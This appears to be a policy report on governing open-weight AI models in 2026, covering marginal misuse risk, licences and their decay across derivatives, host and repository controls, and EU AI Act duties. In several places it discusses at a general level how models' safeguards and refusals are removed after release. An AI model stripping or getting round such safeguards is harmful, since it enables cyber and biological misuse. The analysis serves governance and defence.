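The outages that hit Microsoft 365, American banks and air traffic that November are not evidence of AI misuse. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that officials had not linked any of them to Artex, AI or a cyberattack. A surge in newly found flaws is not evidence of attacks either. On 3 November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

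To find out how much open weights contribute to attacks, investigators would need to record which model each attacker used and how they got access to it. Seized servers could show whether attackers ran their own copies, and hosts could check their logs for attackers who used hosted models.

### Marginal risk, step by step

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) measures the marginal risk of deliberate misuse against closed models and older technology, such as web search. On this view, a critic of a release has to show that the model can give dangerous help, that attackers couldn't get similar help elsewhere, and that existing defences wouldn't cope with the difference.

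*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a six-step framework. The table applies those steps to a new open-weight model in 2026.

| Step | Cyberattack | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Criminals or state-backed groups break into poorly defended networks | A novice or small group tries to make a known pathogen |
| Assess the existing risk | They can use older open-weight models, ordinary hacking tools, or stolen and resold access to closed models | They can read published research and question existing models |
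| Assess the existing defences | Software updates, login checks and attack detection | The difficulty of laboratory work, controls on materials, and public health systems |
| Show what the release adds | Better attacks at lower cost, with no account for anyone to close | More willing and detailed help, of uncertain practical value |
| Judge how hard that is to defend against | Fixes often exist, but many owners install them slowly | Treatments and vaccines may take months or years |
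| State the uncertainties | How many attackers need public weights | Whether good answers lead to success in a laboratory |

For cyberattacks, the added risk depends on the target. An older open-weight model or a stolen account may be enough to attack a company with an unprotected server, so a new release adds little there. It adds more against networks that older open-weight models can't break into, such as the hardened networks that Kimi K3.1 Pro attacked. Before that model's release, only closed models could perform at that level.

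The baseline for judging the marginal risk of open weights should include illicit access to closed models. Such access isn't a full substitute for weights, because a company can cancel a stolen key or block a reseller, but nobody can cut off a private copy of the weights. If access to closed models becomes harder to steal, the marginal risk of open weights will rise even if the models stay the same.

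Drawing on experience with earlier technology, Kapoor and colleagues gave automated detection of software flaws as an example of low marginal risk. That judgement is no longer a good guide to cyber risk in general, because the 2026 models can carry out attacks as well as look for flaws. Their framework still applies, and they expected its results to change as models and defences improved.

The evidence on biology is more limited. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese ones. The test measured how often the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss suggested that releasing the model would add little to what other open-weight models offered. Neither study tested whether people could use the models to do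 anything dangerous in a laboratory.

There is still reason to be more careful with biology than these results alone suggest, because one successful biological attack could kill many people before anyone had a chance to learn from it. Computer security staff can improve their defences by learning from thousands of small break-ins. A developer can therefore reasonably ask for stronger evidence of low marginal risk before publishing a model with advanced biological skills.

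### What defenders gain

AI already helps defenders find flaws. The head of the NCSC said in November that the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month and that AI was speeding up this work, but didn't say how much of the work relied on open-weight models. Security firms and universities found thousands of flaws with GLM-5.3 before its weights were public. Both examples show the value of giving defenders capable models, which developers can do without publishing weights.

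Public weights help defenders who can't get or use access to a closed model. A hospital may not be allowed to send its network traffic records to an outside company. A tester may need working attack code to check that a fix works, and a closed model's filters may block the request. Some defenders may be too small to join a company's early-access programme, or based in a country it excludes. The lag between closed models and comparable open ones gives these defenders no head start, because they get the open model on the same day as attackers.

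Equal access may still favour attackers for now. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* states that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. This is probably because an attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a target's server, while a company that lets an agent change its own systems could cause the outage it wanted to prevent. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

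### Research, privacy and independence

Safety researchers need a model's weights to study its inner workings, test whether fine-tuning removes its safeguards, or measure how compression affects its refusals. AISI's model transparency team uses them. Kapoor and colleagues add that results are hard to reproduce when companies retire closed models, and that built-in safeguards can block legitimate work, such as simulating online behaviour, including abuse.

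This benefit doesn't always require the most capable models. *Deep Ignorance* and Kaya's study of compression both used small ones. Larger models may behave differently, so researchers need some access to them as well, but a developer could give that access to selected teams. Even with the weights, researchers can't trace where a bias came from or check whether a model had already seen the test questions unless they also have the training data.

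Privacy is a clear benefit for people who run a model on their own machines, especially in medicine and finance. The benefit is smaller for the many people who can use the largest models only through a host, since the host receives their prompts.

Another benefit is independence, because a company with its own copy of a model can keep using it after the developer raises prices, changes the model or closes. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models let more people decide how AI should behave, and that having a variety of models reduces the harm from a flaw in any one of them. That protection is weaker if thousands of products depend on the same few base models. Developers of open models also see less of how people use them, which can make the models harder to improve.

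Open-weight models aren't always cheaper than closed ones. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar overall ability. DeepSeek's model cost less on five of seven tests, ranging from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. AISI found much larger savings, partly because it compared DeepSeek's model with Opus 4.5, an expensive closed model. For ordinary tasks, a cheap closed model may cost about the same as an open-weight one.

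### The industry statement of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, the day after UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3's hacking skills, 32 companies and organisations urged American policymakers to support open-weight models and avoid restricting them prematurely. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports their joint statement, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". They argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models could create single points of failure. They also argued that open weights increase competition, reduce costs, and let organisations control their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier.

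The signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks", including that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They concluded that these risks did not justify a ban.

Many signatories would profit from wider use of open-weight models. Nvidia and Dell sell the hardware to run them, Microsoft rents out computing power, and Hugging Face distributes the models. Meta, IBM and Nvidia have published their own, and Y Combinator invests in start-ups that can build on free ones. The statement also defended lawful distillation (training on another model's outputs), which matters to companies that want to catch up with the best closed models.

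OpenAI's position is more mixed because it has published gpt-oss but earns most of its money from closed models. Its signature is therefore somewhat stronger evidence that concern about restrictions goes beyond companies that sell hardware or hosting. Xinhua is China's state news agency, and China also has an interest in the outcome because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models.

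The arguments can be right despite these interests. The claims about privacy and independence follow from how downloads work, and a buyer can check them. The claim about defence needs more evidence, because it depends on how many defenders lack access to closed models and whether they can use open ones as effectively as attackers do.

Hedlin (2026) also argues against a ban in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, but because people would still download Chinese models if American developers stopped publishing weights. Hedlin concludes that the United States would do better to develop safer open-weight models of its own. Hedlin is right that a ban in one country would leave most of today's strongest open-weight models available. But a safer American model would reduce misuse only if attackers lost access to less restricted models or found them less useful, and attackers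 can keep the copies they already have.

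## What can repositories, hosts and framework maintainers enforce?

Once a model's weights are public, inference hosts can enforce the most, because they handle their customers' requests and can refuse them. Repositories can slow a model's spread and label its derivatives, but they can't control copies people already have. Framework maintainers have some influence over developers and default settings, but almost none over users willing to change the code.

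| | What they control | What they do now | How a user gets round them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | Downloads, model pages and labels | Let developers restrict downloads, and remove some models | Find a copy elsewhere or under another name |
| Inference hosts | Requests, accounts and filters | Link requests to accounts; monitoring varies | Switch hosts or run the model privately |
| Framework maintainers | The official code and its default settings | Add support for most popular new models | Change the code or use another program |
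| Developers, through licences | Legal permission to use and sell the model | Mostly restrict large commercial hosts | Ignore the terms and stay anonymous |

### Taking a model down

Hugging Face lets a developer gate a model, so that people have to log in, share contact details and accept terms before downloading it. The developer can also approve each request by hand. But anyone who gets access can upload the files to a site without these checks.

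Hugging Face can also remove models. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how it removed models related to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023. One was a fine-tuned singing model. Hugging Face's staff said that people were clearly using it for political purposes, which broke a custom licence term on a component used to build it. At first, the company redacted the public record of the takedown request. After journalists reported on Gorwa and Veale's research, it restored part of the record and said that the rights holder had made the request.

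A repository can therefore enforce a term set several steps earlier in a model's history, at least when someone complains. The case also shows that this power can be used to suppress political satire as well as dangerous software. Hugging Face doesn't seem to remove models just because they lack refusals, since researchers in 2026 still counted more than 12,000 repositories associated with removing safeguards.

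Removing a model from one repository works only as long as no other repository offers the same files. Alibaba runs ModelScope, the main Chinese repository, so it could keep a Qwen model available there if Hugging Face took it down. Derivatives also make removal harder. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models on the two sites and counts over 300,000 derivatives.

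A model's size does little to prevent copying. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download in about three and a half hours. Distributing that much data to thousands of other people is more expensive, so removing a very large model quickly might keep it from spreading widely.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access alone moves the problem to places that are harder to see and govern. People who get a model through private file-sharing won't see later warnings on its page, and researchers can't count these users. This is a good reason not to remove models routinely, but a weaker objection to removing a few especially harmful ones, because many casual users won't look for them elsewhere.

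### What Apache 2.0 and the Kimi K3 licence allow

Repositories have no use restrictions to enforce on most of the popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. About 61 percent had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, and only 21 percent had an acceptable use policy, which lists banned uses.

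Apache 2.0 allows use for any purpose, but people who pass a model on must include the licence and keep the copyright notices. The licence also grants rights to the developer's patents, but a user who sues over patents in the model loses those rights. Chae and colleagues argue that these broad rights legally prevent a developer from adding a list of banned uses.

Alibaba has published such a list for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Many people who download a Qwen model under Apache 2.0 will never learn that the policy exists. Its penalties, such as warnings and removal, also suit a hosted service better than a downloaded model.

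Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, reproduced on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, is also broad but adds two commercial conditions:

- A company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use, if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in a year.
- A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3".

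Neither condition applies to internal use or to people who use the model through Moonshot or one of its "certified inference partners". Kimi K2's licence had only the display rule (Willison, 2026). Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the new $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

Moonshot can therefore choose which large companies sell Kimi K3, and could require them to monitor for misuse. But the public licence doesn't require monitoring. It includes a general duty to obey the law but no list of banned uses. A criminal group that runs the model privately doesn't need Moonshot's agreement and is already ignoring the law.

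Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires companies that sell access to the model to pass Z.ai's security review if they and their affiliates earn more than $10 billion a year, according to *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026). This covers only a few giant cloud companies, which probably have good security teams already, and exempts small hosts with lax checks.

Brand and Lambert also find that in 2026 the American developers Google and Meta switched to Apache 2.0, while leading Chinese developers added restrictions. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama were among the main models with use policies in the January survey, so these policies may already be less common among new American models.

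### Who could sue whom

A developer that wants to sue over misuse can try copyright or contract law, but both are uncertain. Copyright protects human authorship, whereas an automated training process produces a model's weights. Chae and colleagues know of no settled precedent, and think weights are less likely than source code to qualify for copyright protection.

A contract claim requires the user to have accepted the terms. American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, unless the user had notice of them. Gating helps because it gives the developer a record that a particular account accepted the licence.

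It is even harder to sue someone who got the model from another user. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) cites an argument that developers can't sue these later users for breaking use restrictions, and that the people who passed the model on have no duty to enforce them. The restrictions may also not cover other software that works with the model's output.

Developers and users can face claims as well. People who own rights in the training data may sue regardless of the model's licence. Moonshot's licence excludes the company's liability for damages, but a scam victim who never agreed to the licence could still try to bring a claim under general law.

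Any lawsuit also needs a defendant whom the developer can identify and who has something to lose, such as a cloud company that sells Kimi K3 under its own name. An anonymous attacker does not meet these conditions, so licences have the most force against the companies least likely to use a model for crime.

### How quickly use restrictions disappear

Even when a developer restricts use, people who make derivatives often fail to repeat the restriction. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured this in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, which covered all 2,142,823 public Hugging Face repositories that had no access restrictions in October 2025.

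The researchers first used labels, model cards and repository names to work out which models came from which, and found about 1.03 million parent-child links. They then used a program to search the licences for ethical restrictions, such as bans on surveillance or malware. In a check against 200 labelled licences, 96 percent of those the program flagged contained such restrictions, and it flagged 91 percent of all the licences that had them. Finally, the researchers traced 1,916 original models with restricted licences to 133,812 descendants, up to ten links away.

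Visible restrictions had a half-life of 1.31 steps. If $R(h)$ is the share of descendants that still show a restriction after $h$ steps, then

$$R(h) \approx 2^{-h/1.31}$$

At each step, about 59 percent of the restrictions that were still visible remain visible. If one person fine-tunes a restricted model, another merges the result with a second model, and a third quantizes the merged model, only about one restriction in five is still visible.

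Xu and colleagues also found that a reader could tell from public evidence whether a restriction applies for 38 percent of models one step from the original, 26 percent at six steps and 9 percent at seven. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because the share there falls below 20 percent. The low share at the first step matters more in practice, since most derivatives are only a few steps from the original.

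If someone uploads a quantized copy of a model without its licence, the original terms still apply to later users, but those users will find it hard to know what the terms are.

Some people also replace a restriction with a permissive licence. Among merged models, this happened in 6.6 percent of cases where only some parents had restrictions and 4.5 percent where all did. The difference is small and may partly reflect differences in the models' ages.

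Licence terms seem to persist better in other open software. Xu and colleagues traced packages on PyPI, a repository for the Python programming language, starting from those under the GPL, a licence that requires derived software to keep the same terms. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average strictness of licences fell to 0.42 two steps from the starting packages, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 up to the fifth step. They attribute this to the machine-readable links between packages. Habit may also contribute, since programmers have had decades to learn the GPL's rules.

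*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced models into the applications built on them and found that licences written for machine learning were kept in only 4.2 percent of cases. Some of these changes are not violations, because a programmer may choose a different licence for the application's own code while the model keeps its original one.

Hugging Face could copy the strictest parent's terms to any derivative that lacks a licence. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, this didn't move the horizon when it covered less than half of the unlabelled models. Many model family trees have no licence to inherit. Requiring uploaders to declare a licence worked better, moving the horizon from seven steps to an average of about 20 when it covered three quarters of unlabelled models.

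That result depends on a generous assumption, because the simulation labelled a model as restricted when it had nothing to inherit. This gives readers a definite answer, but it may be wrong if the original developer never wanted any restriction.

### Tracing a model from its weights

Repositories could also check a model's origin without relying on what the uploader declares. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a free tool that compares samples of two models' weights. Its public version takes the name of a repository and returns a result in about two minutes. At that speed, one machine would need about eight years to check all the repositories in the study by Xu and colleagues, but a company like Hugging Face could afford to use a hundred machines and finish in a month.

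The tool is designed to avoid false accusations. It reports whether a model's weights are statistically consistent with the claimed origin, and gives no verdict when the evidence is too weak. It made no false accusations in two sets of tests. But its published family tree covers only 55 models, and it challenges only explicit claims, so someone who wants to hide a model's origin can avoid a challenge by leaving that part of the model's page blank.

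A tool like this also can't check a product whose weights are private. A post on the Open Source Initiative's licence-review mailing list, *Output derivatives clause*, says that Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without disclosing it. If a company doesn't name its base model, that model's developer may never find out that its licence terms apply. The post also proposes a licence covering models trained on another model's output. Such a licence would be even harder to enforce, because many datasets on Hugging Face don't name the model that generated them.

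### Safety cards, use policies and tailored licences

Chae and colleagues propose three documents for each open-weight model. The first is a safety card, a standard form on which the developer reports:

- which other models shaped this one, including any that wrote its training data or graded its answers
- how the developer trained it to behave safely
- how it responded to direct harmful requests, role-play and repeated pressure
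- how much time and effort it took to remove its safeguards
- what nobody tested

Anyone who fine-tunes the model would have to update the card. The second document is an acceptable use policy based on a common template. The third is a revised version of Apache 2.0 that includes the use policy and has terms suited to models, such as one on whether people may train other models on the model's output.

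The safety card is the most useful of the three. Its line on removing safeguards would show which developers had done any worst-case testing, which almost none report now. The card would also require little new infrastructure, because 498 of the 500 models in the survey already have a model card.

Current model cards may contain even less about safety than the survey suggests. Chae and colleagues counted cards that mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks by searching for certain words, and found 256. But one search term matches any word beginning with "capabilit", so the count would include a card that only praises a model's coding capabilities.

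The tailored licence is less promising because developers have already tried something similar. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) adapted Apache 2.0 to restrict harmful uses and required later copies to keep the restrictions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found that 12.1 percent of licensed models on Hugging Face had responsible-use licences of this kind, and 61.5 percent had open-source licences. The rapid loss of restrictions that Xu and colleagues measured happened to models with this kind of licence. Another licence with the same requirement will probably fare no better unless repositories automatically copy the terms to later versions.

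Chae and colleagues accept that lawsuits will be rare. They also suggest that repositories make users acknowledge the safety information before downloading, display well-documented models more prominently, and remove models that people repeatedly misuse. Prominence may be the best of these incentives, because developers want downloads and a repository can grant or withhold it without proving that anyone broke a rule.

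### Hosts' terms for the same model

Customers can agree to different terms for Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B depending on where they get it.

| Source | Terms named | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's download page | Alibaba's custom licence | Nobody, once the user has the files |
| NVIDIA's quantized copy | NVIDIA's Open Model Agreement, with a reference to the original model | Nobody, once the user has the files |
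| Vercel's hosted version | Alibaba Cloud's terms and privacy policies | Vercel, or Alibaba's cloud if it handles the request |

The page for NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* (2026) describes the copy as ready for commercial use. A company that reads only the governing terms might not realise that Alibaba requires large sellers to get its permission. Xu and colleagues measured this problem, which here affects a copy made directly from the original and published by a company with many lawyers.

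Vercel is an American company that provides web hosting and passes requests on to AI models. According to its page for Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B, use of the model is subject to Alibaba Cloud's terms, which suggests that Alibaba's cloud handles at least some of the requests. A customer who chose an American intermediary to keep prompts away from Alibaba, the model's developer, would need to check where requests are sent before using the model.

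Intermediaries also make misuse harder to investigate. The intermediary knows the customer's account, but the host that runs the model may see only requests from the intermediary. If the host notices someone preparing an attack, it may need the intermediary's help to ban that person without blocking the intermediary's other customers.

Tse and colleagues regard identity checks and usage monitoring by repositories and hosts as the main controls left after a release. Hosts are in a fairly strong position to control use of the largest models, because few people can run them privately. Only four hosts on OpenRouter offered Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. If all four checked identities and told each other about serious abuse, a banned user would have far fewer places to go. Hosts would have to reconcile this with privacy law and their promises to customers, and some compete by promising to keep no records.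 These measures would achieve much less for a model that fits on a gaming card, since banned users could more easily run it themselves.

An organisation that runs a model on its own servers also has to do the host's job. According to TechInformed, the NCSC advises organisations using AI agents to decide in advance who approves the system's access, who watches its behaviour and who can stop it. The agent should also get only the permissions it needs, with passwords or keys that soon expire.

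### Could framework maintainers hold a model back?

Framework maintainers look like a possible control point because there are few of them and they often know about a release in advance. If a model has a new architecture, outsiders can't run it efficiently until someone has written code to support it, and most developers want that support in the same handful of programs. Companies pay some of the people who write this code, so a government or a safety organisation would know whom to approach.

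The eleven-week wait for llama.cpp to support Qwen3-Next was not deliberate, but it gives an idea of what refusing support might achieve. It kept many people from running the model on home machines, although data centres already had vLLM and determined llama.cpp users could build the unfinished version. Those who waited could keep using older Qwen models. The delay therefore mostly affected hobbyists, and there is no evidence that it prevented any misuse.

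Support for Qwen3-Next was delayed mostly because the work was difficult. A deliberate refusal by the maintainers would be easier to get around. If they had rejected finished code, its author could have published it as a fork, a separate version of the program that anyone may download.

Framework maintainers can't easily block one model while supporting another with the same architecture. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, for example, runs on code written for Qwen3.5. To block it, maintainers would have to add a check for that model, and a user could delete the check from the open-source code. A check that matched the exact model files would also fail once someone fine-tuned or quantized the model, because that changes the files.

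A project's refusal to support a model would have little effect unless several others refused at the same time. Qwen lists vLLM, SGLang and a newer framework called TokenSpeed for its largest open model, and NVIDIA offers two more ways to serve it. Moonshot publishes its own code with Kimi K3, and Transformers can load that code directly. Such code may be slow, but anyone who wants to write a faster version can copy from it and test against it.

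David Aylward's project with Claude on the Qwen3.8-Flash-Next architecture suggests AI has made that easier too. Writing fast kernels for a 2.4-trillion-parameter model is harder, but a well-funded group could get the same kind of help from AI.

A refusal would also harm safety in some ways. Outside testers such as CAISI need working software to examine downloaded weights, so they would have to wait along with everyone else. Users who moved to a fork might miss security fixes, which many server owners are already slow to install.

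Maintainers have more influence over developers than over users. Developers value support on release day, and Alibaba even rearranged its weight files to suit llama.cpp. Maintainers could promise early review only to developers that publish a safety card or give outside testers the weights at the same time. A developer in a hurry might comply to avoid a worse launch. But vLLM and SGLang compete for the same launches, so either would be at a disadvantage if it set this condition alone. The condition would also have little effect on a model that reuses an existing architecture and needs no review.

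Some researchers hope to control access through hardware instead. Tse and colleagues describe early work on encrypted weights that run only after an authorised decryption step, with the keys managed on the GPU. If an open framework held the keys, users could change its code to save the decrypted weights. Nobody has demonstrated this approach on a model close in size to the largest ones.

### Safer defaults

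Framework maintainers can do more good with default settings, because many people never change them. Transformers, for example, runs code from a model's repository only if the user allows it. But the example commands on Kimi K3's page include that permission, so people who copy them allow the code to run without having to consider the risk.

The most useful new default would be to require a password whenever a server accepts requests from other machines. Strangers can use thousands of private servers in large part because Ollama does not require one. Frameworks could also warn users when a model's chat template differs from the developer's current version, or when a derivative has no licence or safety card.

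Safe defaults can introduce faults. For example, vLLM's security limit on chat-template options helped break Kimi K2's tool calls. Maintainers need to test new defaults on real models before a release and show a clear message when a setting blocks something.

Frameworks could also come with a filter that checks prompts and answers. Users could turn it off, so it would mainly prevent accidents and casual misuse. A filter model with eight billion parameters takes about 8 GB of memory at 8 bits per parameter, which is a quarter of the memory on the best gaming card but less than half a percent of the memory on an eight-GPU server. A sensible default would be to turn the filter on when a server has many users and leave it off for one person at home.

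## What do governments require of open-weight models?

Repositories, hosts and framework maintainers mostly decide for themselves how to treat open-weight models. Governments can compel developers to act, but few have done so. The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of smaller open models from much of the paperwork, but gives developers of the largest ones the same duties as developers of closed models. China regulates companies that offer AI services to the public. The United States has no federal law on publishing weights, and none of the three can recall a copy kept on a private machine.

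| | Main binding rules | Who has to follow them | Since when | What authorities can do about existing copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | Developers, anyone who retrains a model on a huge scale, and companies that build products on one | August 2025 for new models, with fines since August 2026 | Order the developer to stop distribution, and act against products on the EU market |
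| China | Interim Measures on generative AI services | Companies that offer AI services to the public in China | August 2023 | Act against services in China |
| United States (federal) | None on publishing weights | – | – | Prosecute crimes that involve a model |
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | January 2026 | Nothing; penalties fall on the developer |
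| United Kingdom | None specific to open weights as of July 2025 | – | – | Prosecute crimes that involve a model |

### The EU's exemption for open models

The AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the company that develops a model and offers it in the EU under its own name, wherever the company is based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset takes about that many, so most Qwen chat models qualify.

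The official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build the model into their products
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

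Developers don't have to meet the first two duties or appoint a representative if they publish a model under a free and open-source licence and make public its weights and information on its architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because the weights reveal little about that data. DeepLearning.AI reported that Alibaba had not disclosed the training data of Qwen3.8-Max, so Alibaba may not have published the required summary.

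This year's changes to the EU AI Act left the exemption in place. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the final text of an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 16 June. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists eight main changes, none of them to this exemption, and the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July shows no amendment to Article 53.

A developer can lose the exemption through its licence. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which PPC Land (2025) reproduces in full, explain what counts as free and open-source. A licence fails if it requires extra permission above a certain number of users, or a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Alibaba's custom licence for its August flagship requires large sellers of access to ask for permission, so it almost certainly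 fails, as does Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3. Apache 2.0, which covers most of the smaller Qwen models, passes.

Developers can still verify users' identities without losing the exemption. They can also ban uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if the ban is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups. But the Commission considers a developer to be charging for a model if it collects personal data in exchange for a download, unless it uses the data only for security. A developer that collects contact details for marketing through a gated model page could therefore lose its exemption.

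### Where the exemption stops

Even a model with a fully open licence loses the exemption if it poses what the Act calls systemic risk, according to the explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 104* page. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the Commission can designate models below that level.

A common estimate of training computation is

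$$C \approx 6 N_a D$$

where $N_a$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 95 billion active parameters, so it passes the threshold if Alibaba trained it on more than about 17.5 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models of 2025 on about 36 trillion. The same amount would put the flagship at roughly $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, twice the threshold. Qwen4-35B-A3B, with about three billion active parameters, would be at a fifteenth of the threshold. The official count also includes the computation for generating synthetic training data, so a small model that learned from a large one's output may be closer to the limit than this estimate suggests.

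The Act has no 70-billion-parameter cut-off for the full duties, although Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the Act, states that it does.

Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Some of these duties make little sense once the weights are public, because anyone can download the model and the developer can't see most incidents. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges the monitoring problem and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that build on their models.

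A developer can dispute the classification by arguing that its model is not as capable as the most advanced ones. This argument is more promising for open-weight models than for closed ones, because open-weight models trail the best by four to eight months and so arguably don't match them. The Commission has said that the standard will move as the best models improve. But the developer has to prove its case, its duties continue in the meantime, and it can't rely on safeguards it has added. The argument would be hard to make for a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a leading closed model from June on several hacking tests.

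Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which may be before training ends. The Next Web reports that the Commission can also demand to evaluate a model before its release in the EU. If the Commission used that power early, European testers could have much longer than the eleven days outsiders had with Kimi K3.

### A Qwen model on a European server

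If a German company downloads both Qwen models and sells access to them, Alibaba is still the provider. The guidelines assign that role to the developer that uploads a model, not to the repository that stores it. The German company's duties depend on what it does next with the models.

| What the company does | Its position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Serves the original weights or a quantized copy | No duties as a model provider |
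| Fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens | No duties as a model provider |
| Retrains it with more than a third of the original computation | Becomes a provider, with documentation duties limited to its own changes |
| Builds a chatbot on it | Becomes the provider of an AI system and has to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Builds a tool that ranks job applicants | Also has the duties for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 |

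According to Huxiu, Siemens is building Qwen into its product-management software, which puts it in the same position as the chatbot maker. Releasing a model under an open licence doesn't remove the duties that apply to systems built on it.

The one-third rule excludes nearly all derivatives. If the amount of computation used to train the original model is unknown and that model poses systemic risk, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of $10^{25}$ operations. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on a billion tokens takes about $5.7 \times 10^{20}$ operations, nearly 6,000 times less. A company would have to train it on almost six trillion tokens to become a provider. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the criterion now and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

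This is a sensible way to protect small firms from paperwork, but computation is a poor measure of danger, because some of the most worrying changes, such as removing a model's refusals, take very little training. The guidelines leave some room for a stricter reading, since their underlying test is whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication. The guidelines also don't bind anyone, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Even on a stricter reading, a hobbyist who uploads an altered model might not be covered, because the Act applies only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

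A developer can also try to avoid the Act by clearly excluding the EU from its release. A company that then builds the model into a product for the European market becomes the model's provider and takes on all the duties the developer avoided. Apache 2.0 contains no such exclusion, but if Alibaba added one to a future flagship model, a European firm that built a product with it would have to document a model whose training it knows nothing about.

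### What a recall can reach

Alibaba has had duties for its new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as the original Qwen3. The Commission can demand information, evaluate models, require safety measures and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says its AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and uses these powers if those discussions fail.

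The European Commission's strongest power, described on its *Article 93* page, is to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier drew attention to this power on 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents: "We can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

OpenAI could comply with a recall by switching the model off, but Alibaba could only stop distributing Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Article 93 covers only providers, so the Commission couldn't use it against a German host that serves the original weights. National authorities could act against a chatbot the host built, since they supervise AI products whose maker did not develop the underlying model. The Act doesn't apply to people who use a model for private, non-professional purposes.

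One new rule could affect hosts more than the model duties do. According to Orrick, since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems designed to produce such material and those that foreseeably do so because they lack reasonable safeguards. A European host that offers an unfiltered open image model could therefore break the law even if the model's developer is elsewhere.

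Open weights make testing easier for regulators, because they can download a model without asking for access. *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026) reports that the EU was already testing Chinese open-weight models in October to learn what they can and can't do. The power to demand documents is more useful for open-weight models, since the weights don't show how the developer chose its data or what its safety tests found. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) counts that power among the office's most significant, along with independent evaluations and fines.

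The EU's influence comes mostly from the threat of a fine, which works best before a model is released and on companies that want European customers. For Alibaba, a fine of 3 percent of turnover would be billions of dollars. A small laboratory with no European business could ignore the fine, and Europeans could still download its model.

### China's rules on services

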